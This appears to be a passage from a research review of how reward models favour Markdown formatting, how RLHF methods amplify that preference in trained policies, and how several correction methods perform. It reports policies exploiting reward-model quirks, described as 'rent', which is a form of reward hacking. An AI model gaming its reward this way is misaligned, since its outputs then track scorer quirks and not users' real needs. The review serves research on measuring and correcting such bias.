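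Clustering matters much less with 256 candidates. Even if only 1% of the responses to a prompt contain bold text, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 256 does. Clustering alone could keep the share down to 51.9% only if about half of the prompts almost never produced bold text.

Differences in content explain more of the variation in reward than bold text does. Unlike the responses in a matched pair, 256 separate answers also differ in accuracy, completeness, tone and length, which affect the reward too. The first version of the paper lists a standardised reward difference for each format, which appears to be the average gap between responses with and without it. For bold text, it ranges from 0.05 to 0.17 standard deviations.

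A simple calculation connects these gaps to the results. Let $p$ be the share of responses with the format and $d$ the standardised gap in reward, and assume that rewards follow a normal distribution. If the winning response scores $z$ standard deviations above the mean, the share $p'$ of winners with the format is given approximately by

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}\approx\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{dz}.$$

The best of 256 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean. On UltraFeedback prompts, the doubly biased reward model has a gap of 0.15 for bold text, so the formula predicts a rise from 38.7% to 49.0%, and the actual figure was 49.5%. For all 16 combinations of reward model, format and prompt set, the prediction is within three percentage points of the published result.

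With a gap of 0.15, a randomly chosen bold response outscores a randomly chosen plain one only about 54% of the time. This figure, rather than the same reward model's 83% win rate, describes the comparisons in best-of-n sampling.

Length behaves similarly. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found length-related biases in all five reward models it tested on controlled answers to maths questions, although the newer models tended to penalise long answers. However, among 64 candidate responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the absolute correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10.

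### DPO on a model that already uses both formats

Zhang and colleagues next used their four reward models to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct with offline DPO. The model wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, and they trained it for two epochs on the resulting pairs. They plotted the results but did not tabulate them. All four policies used more bold text and more lists than the original model, and the differences between them broadly matched the biases of their reward models.

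This experiment had a control, the reward model trained without formatted pairs, and the control raised both formats too.

A leftover preference for formatting is a weak explanation for the rise in lists, because this reward model chose the list version in only 51% of matched pairs. It may instead have favoured longer or more thorough answers. A reward model could learn to do this from plain text alone, since UltraFeedback's preferred responses average 198 words and its rejected ones 175. If the policy's more thorough answers tend to contain lists, DPO will make lists more common even when the reward model does not favour lists themselves.

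### Offline and online training from a plainer model

Llama-3-8B-Instruct already formats so heavily that further increases are hard to see. To compare training methods, Zhang and colleagues switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, which has had only supervised training on example answers. It used bold text in three of its 805 AlpacaEval answers (0.37%).

They trained it using the doubly biased reward model and 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once, while iterative DPO used them in three rounds of 20,000. With five responses per prompt, each method used the reward model to score about 300,000 responses. The last two rows of the table show policies that other developers trained from the same starting model.

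| Policy | Bold | Lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.42% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.06% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.76% |
| RLHFlow iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.74% | 31.3% |
| OpenRLHF PPO | 7.85% | 57.44% | 33.39% |

The online methods, iterative DPO and PPO, produced five to six times as much bold text as offline DPO. For lists, only iterative DPO was clearly ahead of offline DPO. PPO's lead of 2.1 points could easily be chance. Each figure comes from a single training run.

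Online training increases formatting more than offline DPO does because it keeps sampling from the policy as it changes. If the starting model uses bold text in 0.37% of responses, five samples will include at least one bold response for about 1.8% of prompts, or roughly 1,100 of the 60,000. Offline DPO gets no bold responses beyond these. Once the policy uses bold text in 4.2% of responses, the share of prompts with at least one bold response rises to 19%, or about 3,900 of the next 20,000. The true numbers are lower because bold responses cluster on certain prompts, but the growth from round to round is similar.

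This help wasn't necessary for lists because offline DPO had plenty of examples from the beginning. At a starting rate of 27%, five samples will include at least one list for up to 79% of prompts.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use a general rule for this process. In one small step of reinforcement learning, the average amount of a format changes by approximately

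$$\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(f,r),$$

where $\eta$ reflects the learning rate and the covariance is between the format $f$ and the reward $r$ among responses to the same prompt. If the format is simply present or absent, the covariance equals $p(1-p)d$, with $d$ now the unstandardised gap in reward. At a prevalence of 0.37%, $p(1-p)$ is about 0.004, and at 40% it is 0.24. The same gap in reward therefore adds about 65 times as many percentage points per step at 40% as it does at 0.37%. A rare format spreads slowly at first and then quickly, until it becomes so common that few plain responses remain to replace.

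This also fits the finding that one round of iterative DPO on 20,000 prompts raised formatting about as much as offline DPO on all 60,000. Adding prompts does little to increase formatting when all the responses come from the same model and that model rarely uses formatting.

Fresh samples may not be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues also updated the reference model after every round of iterative DPO. DPO limits how far the policy moves from its reference, so each update let it move again from its new position. An iterative run with a fixed reference would separate the two effects.

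### Was the injected preference responsible?

The online runs had no control using a reward model trained without the artificial formatted pairs. The only comparisons were two runs of iterative DPO with weaker biases, one from 250 bold pairs and one from 500 list pairs. The increase from 0.37% to 26.9% therefore can't be attributed entirely to the artificial pairs, particularly since the reward model trained without them increased both formats in the other experiments.

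The two outside policies make the attribution even harder. Zhang and colleagues include them because they share the starting model, code base and settings, but their reward models were trained on more data. RLHFlow's policy used bold text in 41.5% of answers, compared with 26.9% for the policy trained with the deliberately biased reward model. OpenRLHF's used it in only 7.85%. An ordinary reward model can evidently lead a policy to use bold text more often than a deliberately biased one does, or much less often.

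RLHFlow's preference dataset contains bold text in 2.4% of preferred responses, and the policy used it about 17 times as often. Even if RLHFlow's reward model learned from that dataset, the ratio would not show that the reward model exaggerated the preference for bold text in its labels, because training can push a policy past the prevalence in the data. The policy's use of bold text keeps rising as long as bold responses score higher and the penalty for diverging from the starting model allows it.

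### Did more formatting make the policies worse?

Zhang and colleagues monitored the length-controlled AlpacaEval score during training. This score is a policy's win rate against GPT-4's answers, adjusted to estimate what it would be if both answers were equally long. Under iterative DPO, it rose from 10.2% to 20.72%, 28.34% and finally 33.06%.

However, the judge is GPT-4, and the adjustment covers length but not formatting. GPT-4 Turbo favours bold text, so some of the gain may come from the formatting itself. Formatting is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because OpenRLHF's policy has the highest score in the table and uses little bold text.

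Tests with checkable answers showed no gain comparable to the large one on AlpacaEval. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, iterative DPO raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.5%, while PPO lowered it to 73.6%. On a harder maths test and a programming test, all three trained policies scored within 1.4 points of the starting model. Heavier formatting did not clearly harm maths or programming ability.

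### Reinforcement learning with ordinary reward models

More recently, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama policies on small Qwen and Llama reward models that nobody had deliberately biased. Two 8B models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series labelled the preference pairs and served as the standard of quality. Each policy trained for 600 steps of 512 responses, or about 307,000 responses in total, using RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average for other responses to the same prompt.

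The paper defines "rent" as a response's standardised reward minus the standardised score the Skywork models give it. To measure how much of the rent comes from formatting, Wang, Du and colleagues used a script to remove the Markdown from the policies' responses, then scored them again.

For the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the growth in rent by step 600. At step 100 the figure was −20%, because the Skywork models then rewarded the policy's formatting more than the Qwen reward model did. Best-of-256 sampling from the starting policy produced no such excess, so the policy apparently had to learn to write responses that it had rarely or never written before.

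The result depended on the reward model. For policies trained on the Llama reward model, formatting never accounted for more than 4% of the growth in rent. The Llama and Qwen reward models' preference pairs came from the same pool, but the Qwen model was trained on far fewer of them, so the two differ in more than their base model. A policy with a low figure may still use a lot of formatting, because rent excludes any formatting that the Skywork models value equally.

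Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted the Markdown in responses from six Qwen policies in this experiment. After reinforcement learning, the average response contained 16.5 headings or bold phrases and 15.5 list markers in about 500 tokens, or roughly one formatting element every 16 tokens.

Deleting the headings and bold text from 18,537 of these responses lowered the Qwen reward model's score by 0.17 standard deviations and the Skywork models' average score by 0.31. Deleting only the list markers lowered the scores by 0.03 and 0.04. So the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, some of which do very well on RM-Bench, still score the same words substantially higher with headings and bold text. The larger drops come from removing every heading and bold phrase in a heavily formatted response, so the bonus for a single bold phrase is probably much smaller.

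Deleting all the formatting at once lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate effects, and the Skywork score by only 0.22. Wang, Zhang and colleagues take the Qwen result to mean that headings and list markers partly substitute for each other. But the combined deletion also joins the list items into a paragraph, while deleting only the markers leaves each item on its own line. Some of the extra loss may therefore be due to the missing line breaks.

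### How quickly does a policy respond?

To measure speed, Wang, Zhang and colleagues resumed training from three of the policies with two versions of the reward model. One gave a higher reward to headings, bold text and list markers, and the other was a control with the original rewards. The difference between the resulting policies followed the curve

$$A\left(1-e^{-t/\tau}\right),$$

where $t$ is the number of training steps, $A$ is the final difference and $\tau$ is the number of steps needed to reach 63% of it.

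| Penalty for diverging from the starting model | Final difference, $A$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 steps |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 steps |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 steps |

With the middle setting, the policy made 63% of the change in 28 steps, or about 14,000 scored responses, and 95% in 84 steps, which is a small part of a typical run. But these policies already used a lot of Markdown, so their samples contained plenty of variation for the new reward to act on. A policy that started with almost no bold text would take longer.

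Strengthening the penalty reduces formatting less than theory predicts. Raising it fourfold, from 0.0025 to 0.01, should cut the difference to about a quarter at the theoretical optimum, but it cut the difference only to about half. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that training itself adds an implicit restraint, perhaps through limits on the size of each update, which matters most when the explicit penalty is weak. Their later test supported this when the reward for formatting was increased but not when it was reduced.

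The size of the margins in matched pairs is a fair guide to how a policy's formatting will change. Across a larger set of runs with altered rewards, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared two forecasts they had fixed before training. One used the change in score when a script deletes a format, and the other used the covariance between the format and the change in reward among the policy's own responses.

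| What changed in the policy | Explained by deletion scores | Explained by covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold text | 87% | 71% |
| List markers | 66% | 91% |
| Length | 7% | 84% |

Deletion scores did better for headings and bold text than for lists. They failed on length, because deleting asterisks does not show whether a reward model also favours the longer answers in which headings and bold text tend to appear. A policy trained on a reward model that favours both can become more verbose as well as more formatted, even if a matched-pair test shows only a preference for formatting.

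### Formatting in released models

Open models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each training stage show how formatting changes in ordinary training. Wang, Du and colleagues examined Tulu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B. Between supervised training and the end of DPO, the share of responses with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points respectively. It then stayed flat during the final stage, which used reinforcement learning without a reward model, on tasks with checkable answers.

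The timing suggests that the increase came from preference data. A reward model may not have been necessary, since DPO can train a policy to use more formatting directly from the labels.

The first version of Zhang and colleagues' paper reports how often several models near the top of the 2024 AlpacaEval leaderboard used these formats on the benchmark's prompts. SimPO and WPO are variants of DPO.

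| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.6% | 67.5% | 0.4% |
| – with SimPO | 64.3% | 75.5% | 0.6% |
| – with WPO | 71.7% | 76.9% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 86.9% | 79.4% | 6.0% |
| – with DPO | 94.3% | 84.0% | 5.3% |
| – with SimPO | 90.9% | 76.3% | 4.1% |
| – with WPO | 96.4% | 82.0% | 8.9% |

Further preference training increased bold text in all five cases and lists in four. However, most of the formatting was already present in the chat models that Meta and Google had released, and the table does not show which part of the companies' own training introduced it.

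The Gemma model trained with SimPO is the most informative, because Zhang and colleagues identify its reward model as ArmoRM. In matched pairs, ArmoRM strongly favoured bold text, did not clearly favour or penalise lists or emoji, and penalised exclamation marks. After training, bold text rose by four points and the share of answers with exclamation marks fell from 50% to 31%. Lists and emoji also fell, but the drops are small enough that they could be due to chance.

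Developers can also adjust a model's style directly after training it on a reward model, so a commercial model's style is poor evidence about its reward model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had responded to users' preferences by changing how often ChatGPT uses em dashes, though his reported remark did not concern bold text, lists or emoji. The same paper found 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1 and none from Meta's Llama chat models, and it attributes such differences to RLHF. Its comparison of a base Llama model with the chat version cannot establish this, because the chat version also had supervised training.

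### Could emoji spread in the same way?

None of these experiments trained a policy on a reward model known to favour emoji. A policy can be rewarded only for a format that it sometimes produces, and emoji are rare in most models' answers. At the theoretical optimum of training with a divergence penalty $\beta$, the probability of each response is proportional to

$$\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

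where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The reward multiplies the probability that a response already had. If that probability is zero, no reward can raise it.

A format's initial rarity does little by itself to stop training from making it common. The model whose use of bold text rose from 0.37% to 26.9% of answers under iterative DPO initially used emoji in 0.87% of its answers, more than twice as often as bold text. The odds of bold text grew about a hundredfold, which under the formula requires a reward bonus of only 4.6 times $\beta$. By the same formula, an equal bonus for emoji would have made them even more common than bold text became.

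Emoji could spread less for two reasons. They may appear almost only in social media posts, so for most prompts the reward model never scores a response that contains one. Reward models also differ more in whether they favour emoji than in whether they favour bold text. A policy trained on FsfairX's scores would probably use fewer emoji, and one trained on Skywork-Critic's choices would probably use more. The released Gemma models are consistent with this, as the share of their answers containing emoji rose from 6.0% to 8.9% after WPO but fell slightly after DPO and SimPO.

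## What happens when researchers try to remove the preference?

The simplest remedy is to delete the training pairs that contain formatting. When Zhang and colleagues did this, their reward model lost its preference for bold text and lists but became less accurate. On RewardBench's Chat Hard section, which contains harder comparisons between chat answers, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. It also fell by 6.1 points on ordinary chat, 7.6 on safety and 3.7 on reasoning.

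The loss probably occurred because deletion discarded more than half of the training pairs, along with whatever the reward model could have learned from them about content. Losing formatting as a clue to the right answer is unlikely to explain it, because Zhang and colleagues had already removed the RewardBench pairs in which only one response had bold text or a list.

### Training data aimed at other biases

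Adding training data can change preferences that nobody targeted. The further training that turned FsfairX into OffsetBias-RM targeted several biases, including one towards long answers, but not formatting. In Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs, it lowered the win rate for bold text from 95.5% to 77.5% but raised the win rate for lists from 68.5% to 84%. Both changes are much larger than the sampling error, so a reward model evidently doesn't have a single preference for all formatting.

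The same training looks better on RM-Bench, which compares correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured FsfairX's accuracy at 88.4% on the Easy group and 49.8% on Hard, a gap of 39 points. The gap for OffsetBias-RM is only 27 points. These figures come from different papers, which may average the domains differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Since RM-Bench varies length as well as Markdown, a reward model can improve on Hard while its preference for lists gets stronger.

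### Teaching the reward model that structure loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the preference for structure directly, along with preferences for the other four features they had studied. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, for example by turning prose into a list, leaving the preferred response unchanged. They then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs, mixed with examples from Chatbot Arena.

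The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and average RewardBench accuracy hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this increase an overcorrection, because the original models already favoured structure as often as people did.

A rise of 4.7 points on 100 test pairs could partly be chance, but the method makes an overcorrection likely. The structured response loses in every new pair, so training on these pairs always pushes the model towards a larger penalty for structure, whatever people prefer. *Selective Tie Learning* analyses a milder approach, which adds pairs that differ only in a spurious feature and labels them as ties. The loss on such a pair is smallest when the feature has no effect on the reward. For lists, no effect would still be too little if people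 find them useful. To match people's preferences, the new pairs would need labels from people who had compared the two versions.

### Separate rewards for quality and format

Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that keeps all the data. Their reward model has two outputs, or heads. One gives a quality reward $r^A$ and the other a format reward $r^D$. The Bradley–Terry loss uses the sum of the two, so together they have to account for the labels. An additional penalty determines what each head learns:

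$$\lambda\big(\,|\rho(r^A,k)|-\rho(r^D,k)\,\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of bold words or list items in a response, $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across a batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training calculates the penalty separately for preferred and rejected responses. Minimising it pushes the quality reward's correlation with formatting towards zero and the format reward's correlation towards one. The format head can then absorb whatever formatting contributes to the labels, and only the quality reward is needed to score new responses. (The paper's text names the format reward at this point, but that contradicts its equations and is probably a slip.)

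The penalty is unstable for bold text because bold text is rare. About 3% of UltraFeedback's preferred responses contain any, which is roughly four in a batch of 128. A correlation that depends on four responses varies a lot from batch to batch, and it is undefined when no response in the batch contains bold text. Zhang and colleagues solved this by grouping pairs by whether they contain the format and skipping the penalty for groups without it. The table shows their results, with $\lambda = 0.2$ wherever they used the penalty.

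| Training | Bold win rate | List win rate | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Bold penalty, not grouped | 53.5% | – | 81.5% | 60.9% | 70.7% | 77.6% |
| Bold penalty, grouped | 52.5% | – | 97.5% | 71.1% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
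| List penalty, not grouped | – | 55.0% | 92.7% | 67.9% | 76.3% | 84.8% |
| List penalty, grouped | – | 54.0% | 97.5% | 71.3% | 83.0% | 88.6% |
| Both penalties, grouped | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Without grouping, penalising bold text lowers the Chat Hard score by 10.5 points, while penalising lists, which are much more common, lowers it by 3.5. With grouping, the score barely drops. A weaker grouped penalty on bold text, with $\lambda = 0.1$, gives a win rate of 54.5% and slightly higher accuracy than the stronger one.

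These results help to explain why deleting the formatted pairs lowered accuracy so much. The model with both penalties has almost the same win rates as the one trained without those pairs, yet it is 8.4 points more accurate on Chat Hard. Deletion therefore lowered accuracy by removing what the pairs teach about content, rather than by removing the preference for formatting.

Removing the preference can change how a reward model ranks chat models. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight models on AlpacaEval prompts with a standard reward model and then with a corrected one. In the corrected ranking, all four Llama models fell, including Llama 3 70B, which went from second to fifth. The other four models, based on GPT-4 or Claude, all rose. Zhang and colleagues did not use the corrected reward model to train a policy.

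A win rate near 50% is also a questionable target for lists, because Bharadwaj and colleagues' panels chose the structured version about 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues checked their corrected models against RewardBench's labels, but that check can't show whether people would miss the preference for lists once it was removed.

Li, Cheng and colleagues replace the correlation with mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. They train the reward model so that its reward stays informative about the labels but carries less information about the unwanted feature. Their figures for the uncorrected model come from Zhang and colleagues, who used a different version of Llama, so some of the apparent improvement for bold text and lists could be due to the different version.

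### Changing the weight of existing pairs

Patterning keeps the existing pairs but changes how much each one counts in training. Wang and colleagues first trained a reward model on 74,508 Skywork pairs, then sampled many slightly altered copies of it. If the copies that fit a particular training pair better also tend to do better on RM-Bench's Hard group, giving that pair more weight should improve Hard accuracy. The weight of pair $j$ is

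$$\rho_j = 1+\alpha\,(\chi^{+}d\mu)_j.$$

The matrix $\chi$ holds the estimated effect of each training pair on the loss for each RM-Bench group, and $\chi^{+}$ is its pseudo-inverse. The vector $d\mu$ is the desired change in those losses, here an increase on Easy and a decrease on Normal and Hard, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses. They then trained a new reward model with the new weights.

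| Domain | Easy: before / after | Normal: before / after | Hard: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% / 65.5% | 73.2% / 74.3% | 29.9% / 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% / 73.2% | 52.2% / 52.9% | 29.1% / 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7% / 77.3% | 60.6% / 58.4% | 21.4% / 35.2% |
| Safety: should refuse | 99.1% / 92.8% | 98.6% / 99.4% | 96.9% / 99.8% |
| Safety: should answer | 96.3% / 52.2% | 92.2% / 75.4% | 74.9% / 89.1% |
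| Overall | 87.6% / 73.6% | 70.6% / 69.1% | 42.4% / 56.6% |

Overall, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 points on Easy. The reward model may have stopped relying on style, or it may have learned an opposing preference, such as one for short answers, that offsets the old one on average.

Some loss on Easy is unavoidable, because the style bonus had been helping there. If reward margins follow a normal distribution with the same spread in each group, weakening the bonus enough to produce the observed gain on Hard would lower the Easy score by about nine points. The actual loss was 14 points, so something else must have changed too.

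The results by domain suggest that the new model has acquired the opposite preference on harmless safety prompts, where it is far more accurate when the correct answer has the plainer or shorter style. Wang and colleagues traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal lost to an answer at least twice as long. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27. Resetting those weights to 1 reduced the fall on Easy for these prompts from 44.1 points to 13.3, while the overall gain on Hard stayed about the same.

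In chat, the average effect of style has almost disappeared, since Easy and Hard accuracy are now both about 66%. But accuracy is 74% when the styles match. If style no longer mattered, we would expect about 74% in every group, unless answers in different styles are harder to compare anyway. Style may therefore still raise some scores and lower others. In code, nothing changed, and in maths a 42-point gap remains.

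A second version set separate targets for each domain. It gained 10.2 points on Hard and lost 5.6 on Easy, close to the six-point loss expected from a weaker style bonus. It also lost 4.3 points of accuracy on a different benchmark, RewardBench 2, where the first version lost 1.4. Because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to calculate the weights and to test the result, some of the improvement may be specific to that benchmark.

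None of this shows that patterning reduced the preference for Markdown itself, because the first version acted mainly on length.

With other base models, the same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points (Gemma 2 2B), 13.6 points (Gemma 2 27B) and only 2.8 points (Llama 3.1 8B). If the preference came from the data alone, the same correction should help every base model about equally. The base model therefore seems to partly determine how strongly a reward model learns to favour style from a given pair.

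### Editing a trained reward model

Other methods change how an already trained model calculates its scores. Shinoda and colleagues find neurons whose activity rises or falls with any of five features: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. They then set those neurons to their median values. They compared this edit with an existing correction that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts that part. *SteerRM*, which suppresses features that respond to Markdown, is the only method in the table below aimed specifically at formatting. Its results are quoted from Wang and colleagues.

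| Correction | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM | Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| SteerRM | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −5.0 | −0.8 | +9.2 |
| SteerRM | GRM-Gemma2-2B | −4.3 | −0.1 | +5.7 |
| Length regression | GRM-Gemma2-2B | −17.2 | −1.3 | +21.3 |
| Length regression | FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |
| Neuron edit | GRM-Gemma2-2B | −0.5 | +0.4 | +1.9 |
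| Neuron edit | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

The two versions of GRM-Gemma2-2B may not be identical. The length regression ignores Markdown, yet it adds 30 points to FsfairX's Hard accuracy, so a gain on Hard is weak evidence that a method has reduced a preference for formatting. The regression also overcorrects, leaving FsfairX at 80.1% on Hard and 59.6% on Easy. *SteerRM* reports smaller effects, but they are better evidence about Markdown.

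### Did the edits reduce bold text?

Shinoda and colleagues measured bold text separately, both in the reward models' choices and in a policy trained on them. Each reward model ranked five responses per prompt to make preference pairs for DPO, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how often the preferred response had more bold text than the rejected one, excluding ties. It also shows the average number of double asterisks (two per bold phrase) in Gemma 2 9B's answers after training. The average before training was 14.8.

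| Scores used | More bold preferred: GRM | More bold preferred: FsfairX | Markers per answer: GRM | Markers per answer: FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.3% | 67.1% | 21.2 | 18.6 |
| Fixed penalty for length | 55.4% | 59.3% | 18.3 | 15.3 |
| Length regression | 63.5% | 61.3% | 20.0 | 14.2 |
| Neuron edit | 65.0% | 68.3% | 20.1 | 18.4 |

The neuron edit barely changed the preference for bold text, even though bold was one of its targets. A length penalty reduced it more, because longer answers usually contain more bold phrases. But length doesn't explain the whole preference. With the penalty, GRM scored the longer response higher in only 26% of pairs, but it still scored the one with more bold text higher in 55%.

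Penalising length made the policy's answers shorter but no less heavily formatted. They contained 11.2 bold markers per 1,000 characters before training, about 13.8 after training on GRM's original scores, and about 15.3 after training with the length penalty. With FsfairX, the rate stayed between 11 and 12 with or without the penalty.

Shinoda and colleagues found that the neurons most closely related to these features are mainly in the reward models' early layers. The models may detect bold text there, but the weak effect of the edit suggests that bold text also affects the reward through other neurons.

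### Choosing a correction for each dataset

*BiasReducer* shows a similar difference between detecting a feature and finding its effect on the reward. Liu and colleagues edit only the weights $w$ of the final layer, which turn the model's internal state into a reward. For each feature, they find the direction $C$ in which the internal state varies with the feature, then reduce the weights along it:

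$$w' = w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C.$$

Liu and colleagues' candidate corrections cover length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. For a new dataset, their method ranks the corrections by how strongly each feature is related to the reward and how much the correction would change the scores. Applying up to four corrections at once raised accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard group by an average of 8.3 points across five reward models, with gains from 5.2 to 13.0. When they tested single corrections, the direction $C$ gave an average gain of 6.2 points, compared with 0.5 for the direction their autoencoder uses to represent the feature.

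The 8.3-point average combines corrections for several features, so it does not measure formatting alone. The Hard pairs also do not show whether the edited model has begun to favour plain or short answers. Arena-StyleConflict, where the average gain was 18.0 points, cannot show this either, because voters chose the shorter response in every pair.

With $\lambda=1$, the edit removes all covariance between the reward and the detected feature on the data used to calculate $C$. This can overcorrect if responses with lists also tend to have better content, because the reward then has to penalise lists to offset that better content. Zhang and colleagues' two-head model did not overcorrect, since its win rates on matched pairs were slightly above 50%. The same test would show whether *BiasReducer* overcorrects.

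Liu and colleagues also trained two small policies on the original and edited scores of RM-Mistral-7B, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers. For the Qwen policy, training on the original scores lengthened the average answer from 274 words to 331, while training on the edited scores lengthened it only to 285. The edited scores made both policies less verbose and less sycophantic, and the quality of their answers was similar or better. These tests did not count bold text, lists or emoji, so the policies may still have used more of each.

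A successful correction could increase the use of emoji. The edit reduces a feature's influence whether the reward model favours or penalises it. FsfairX, for example, penalises emoji, so removing that influence would raise the scores of responses that contain them.
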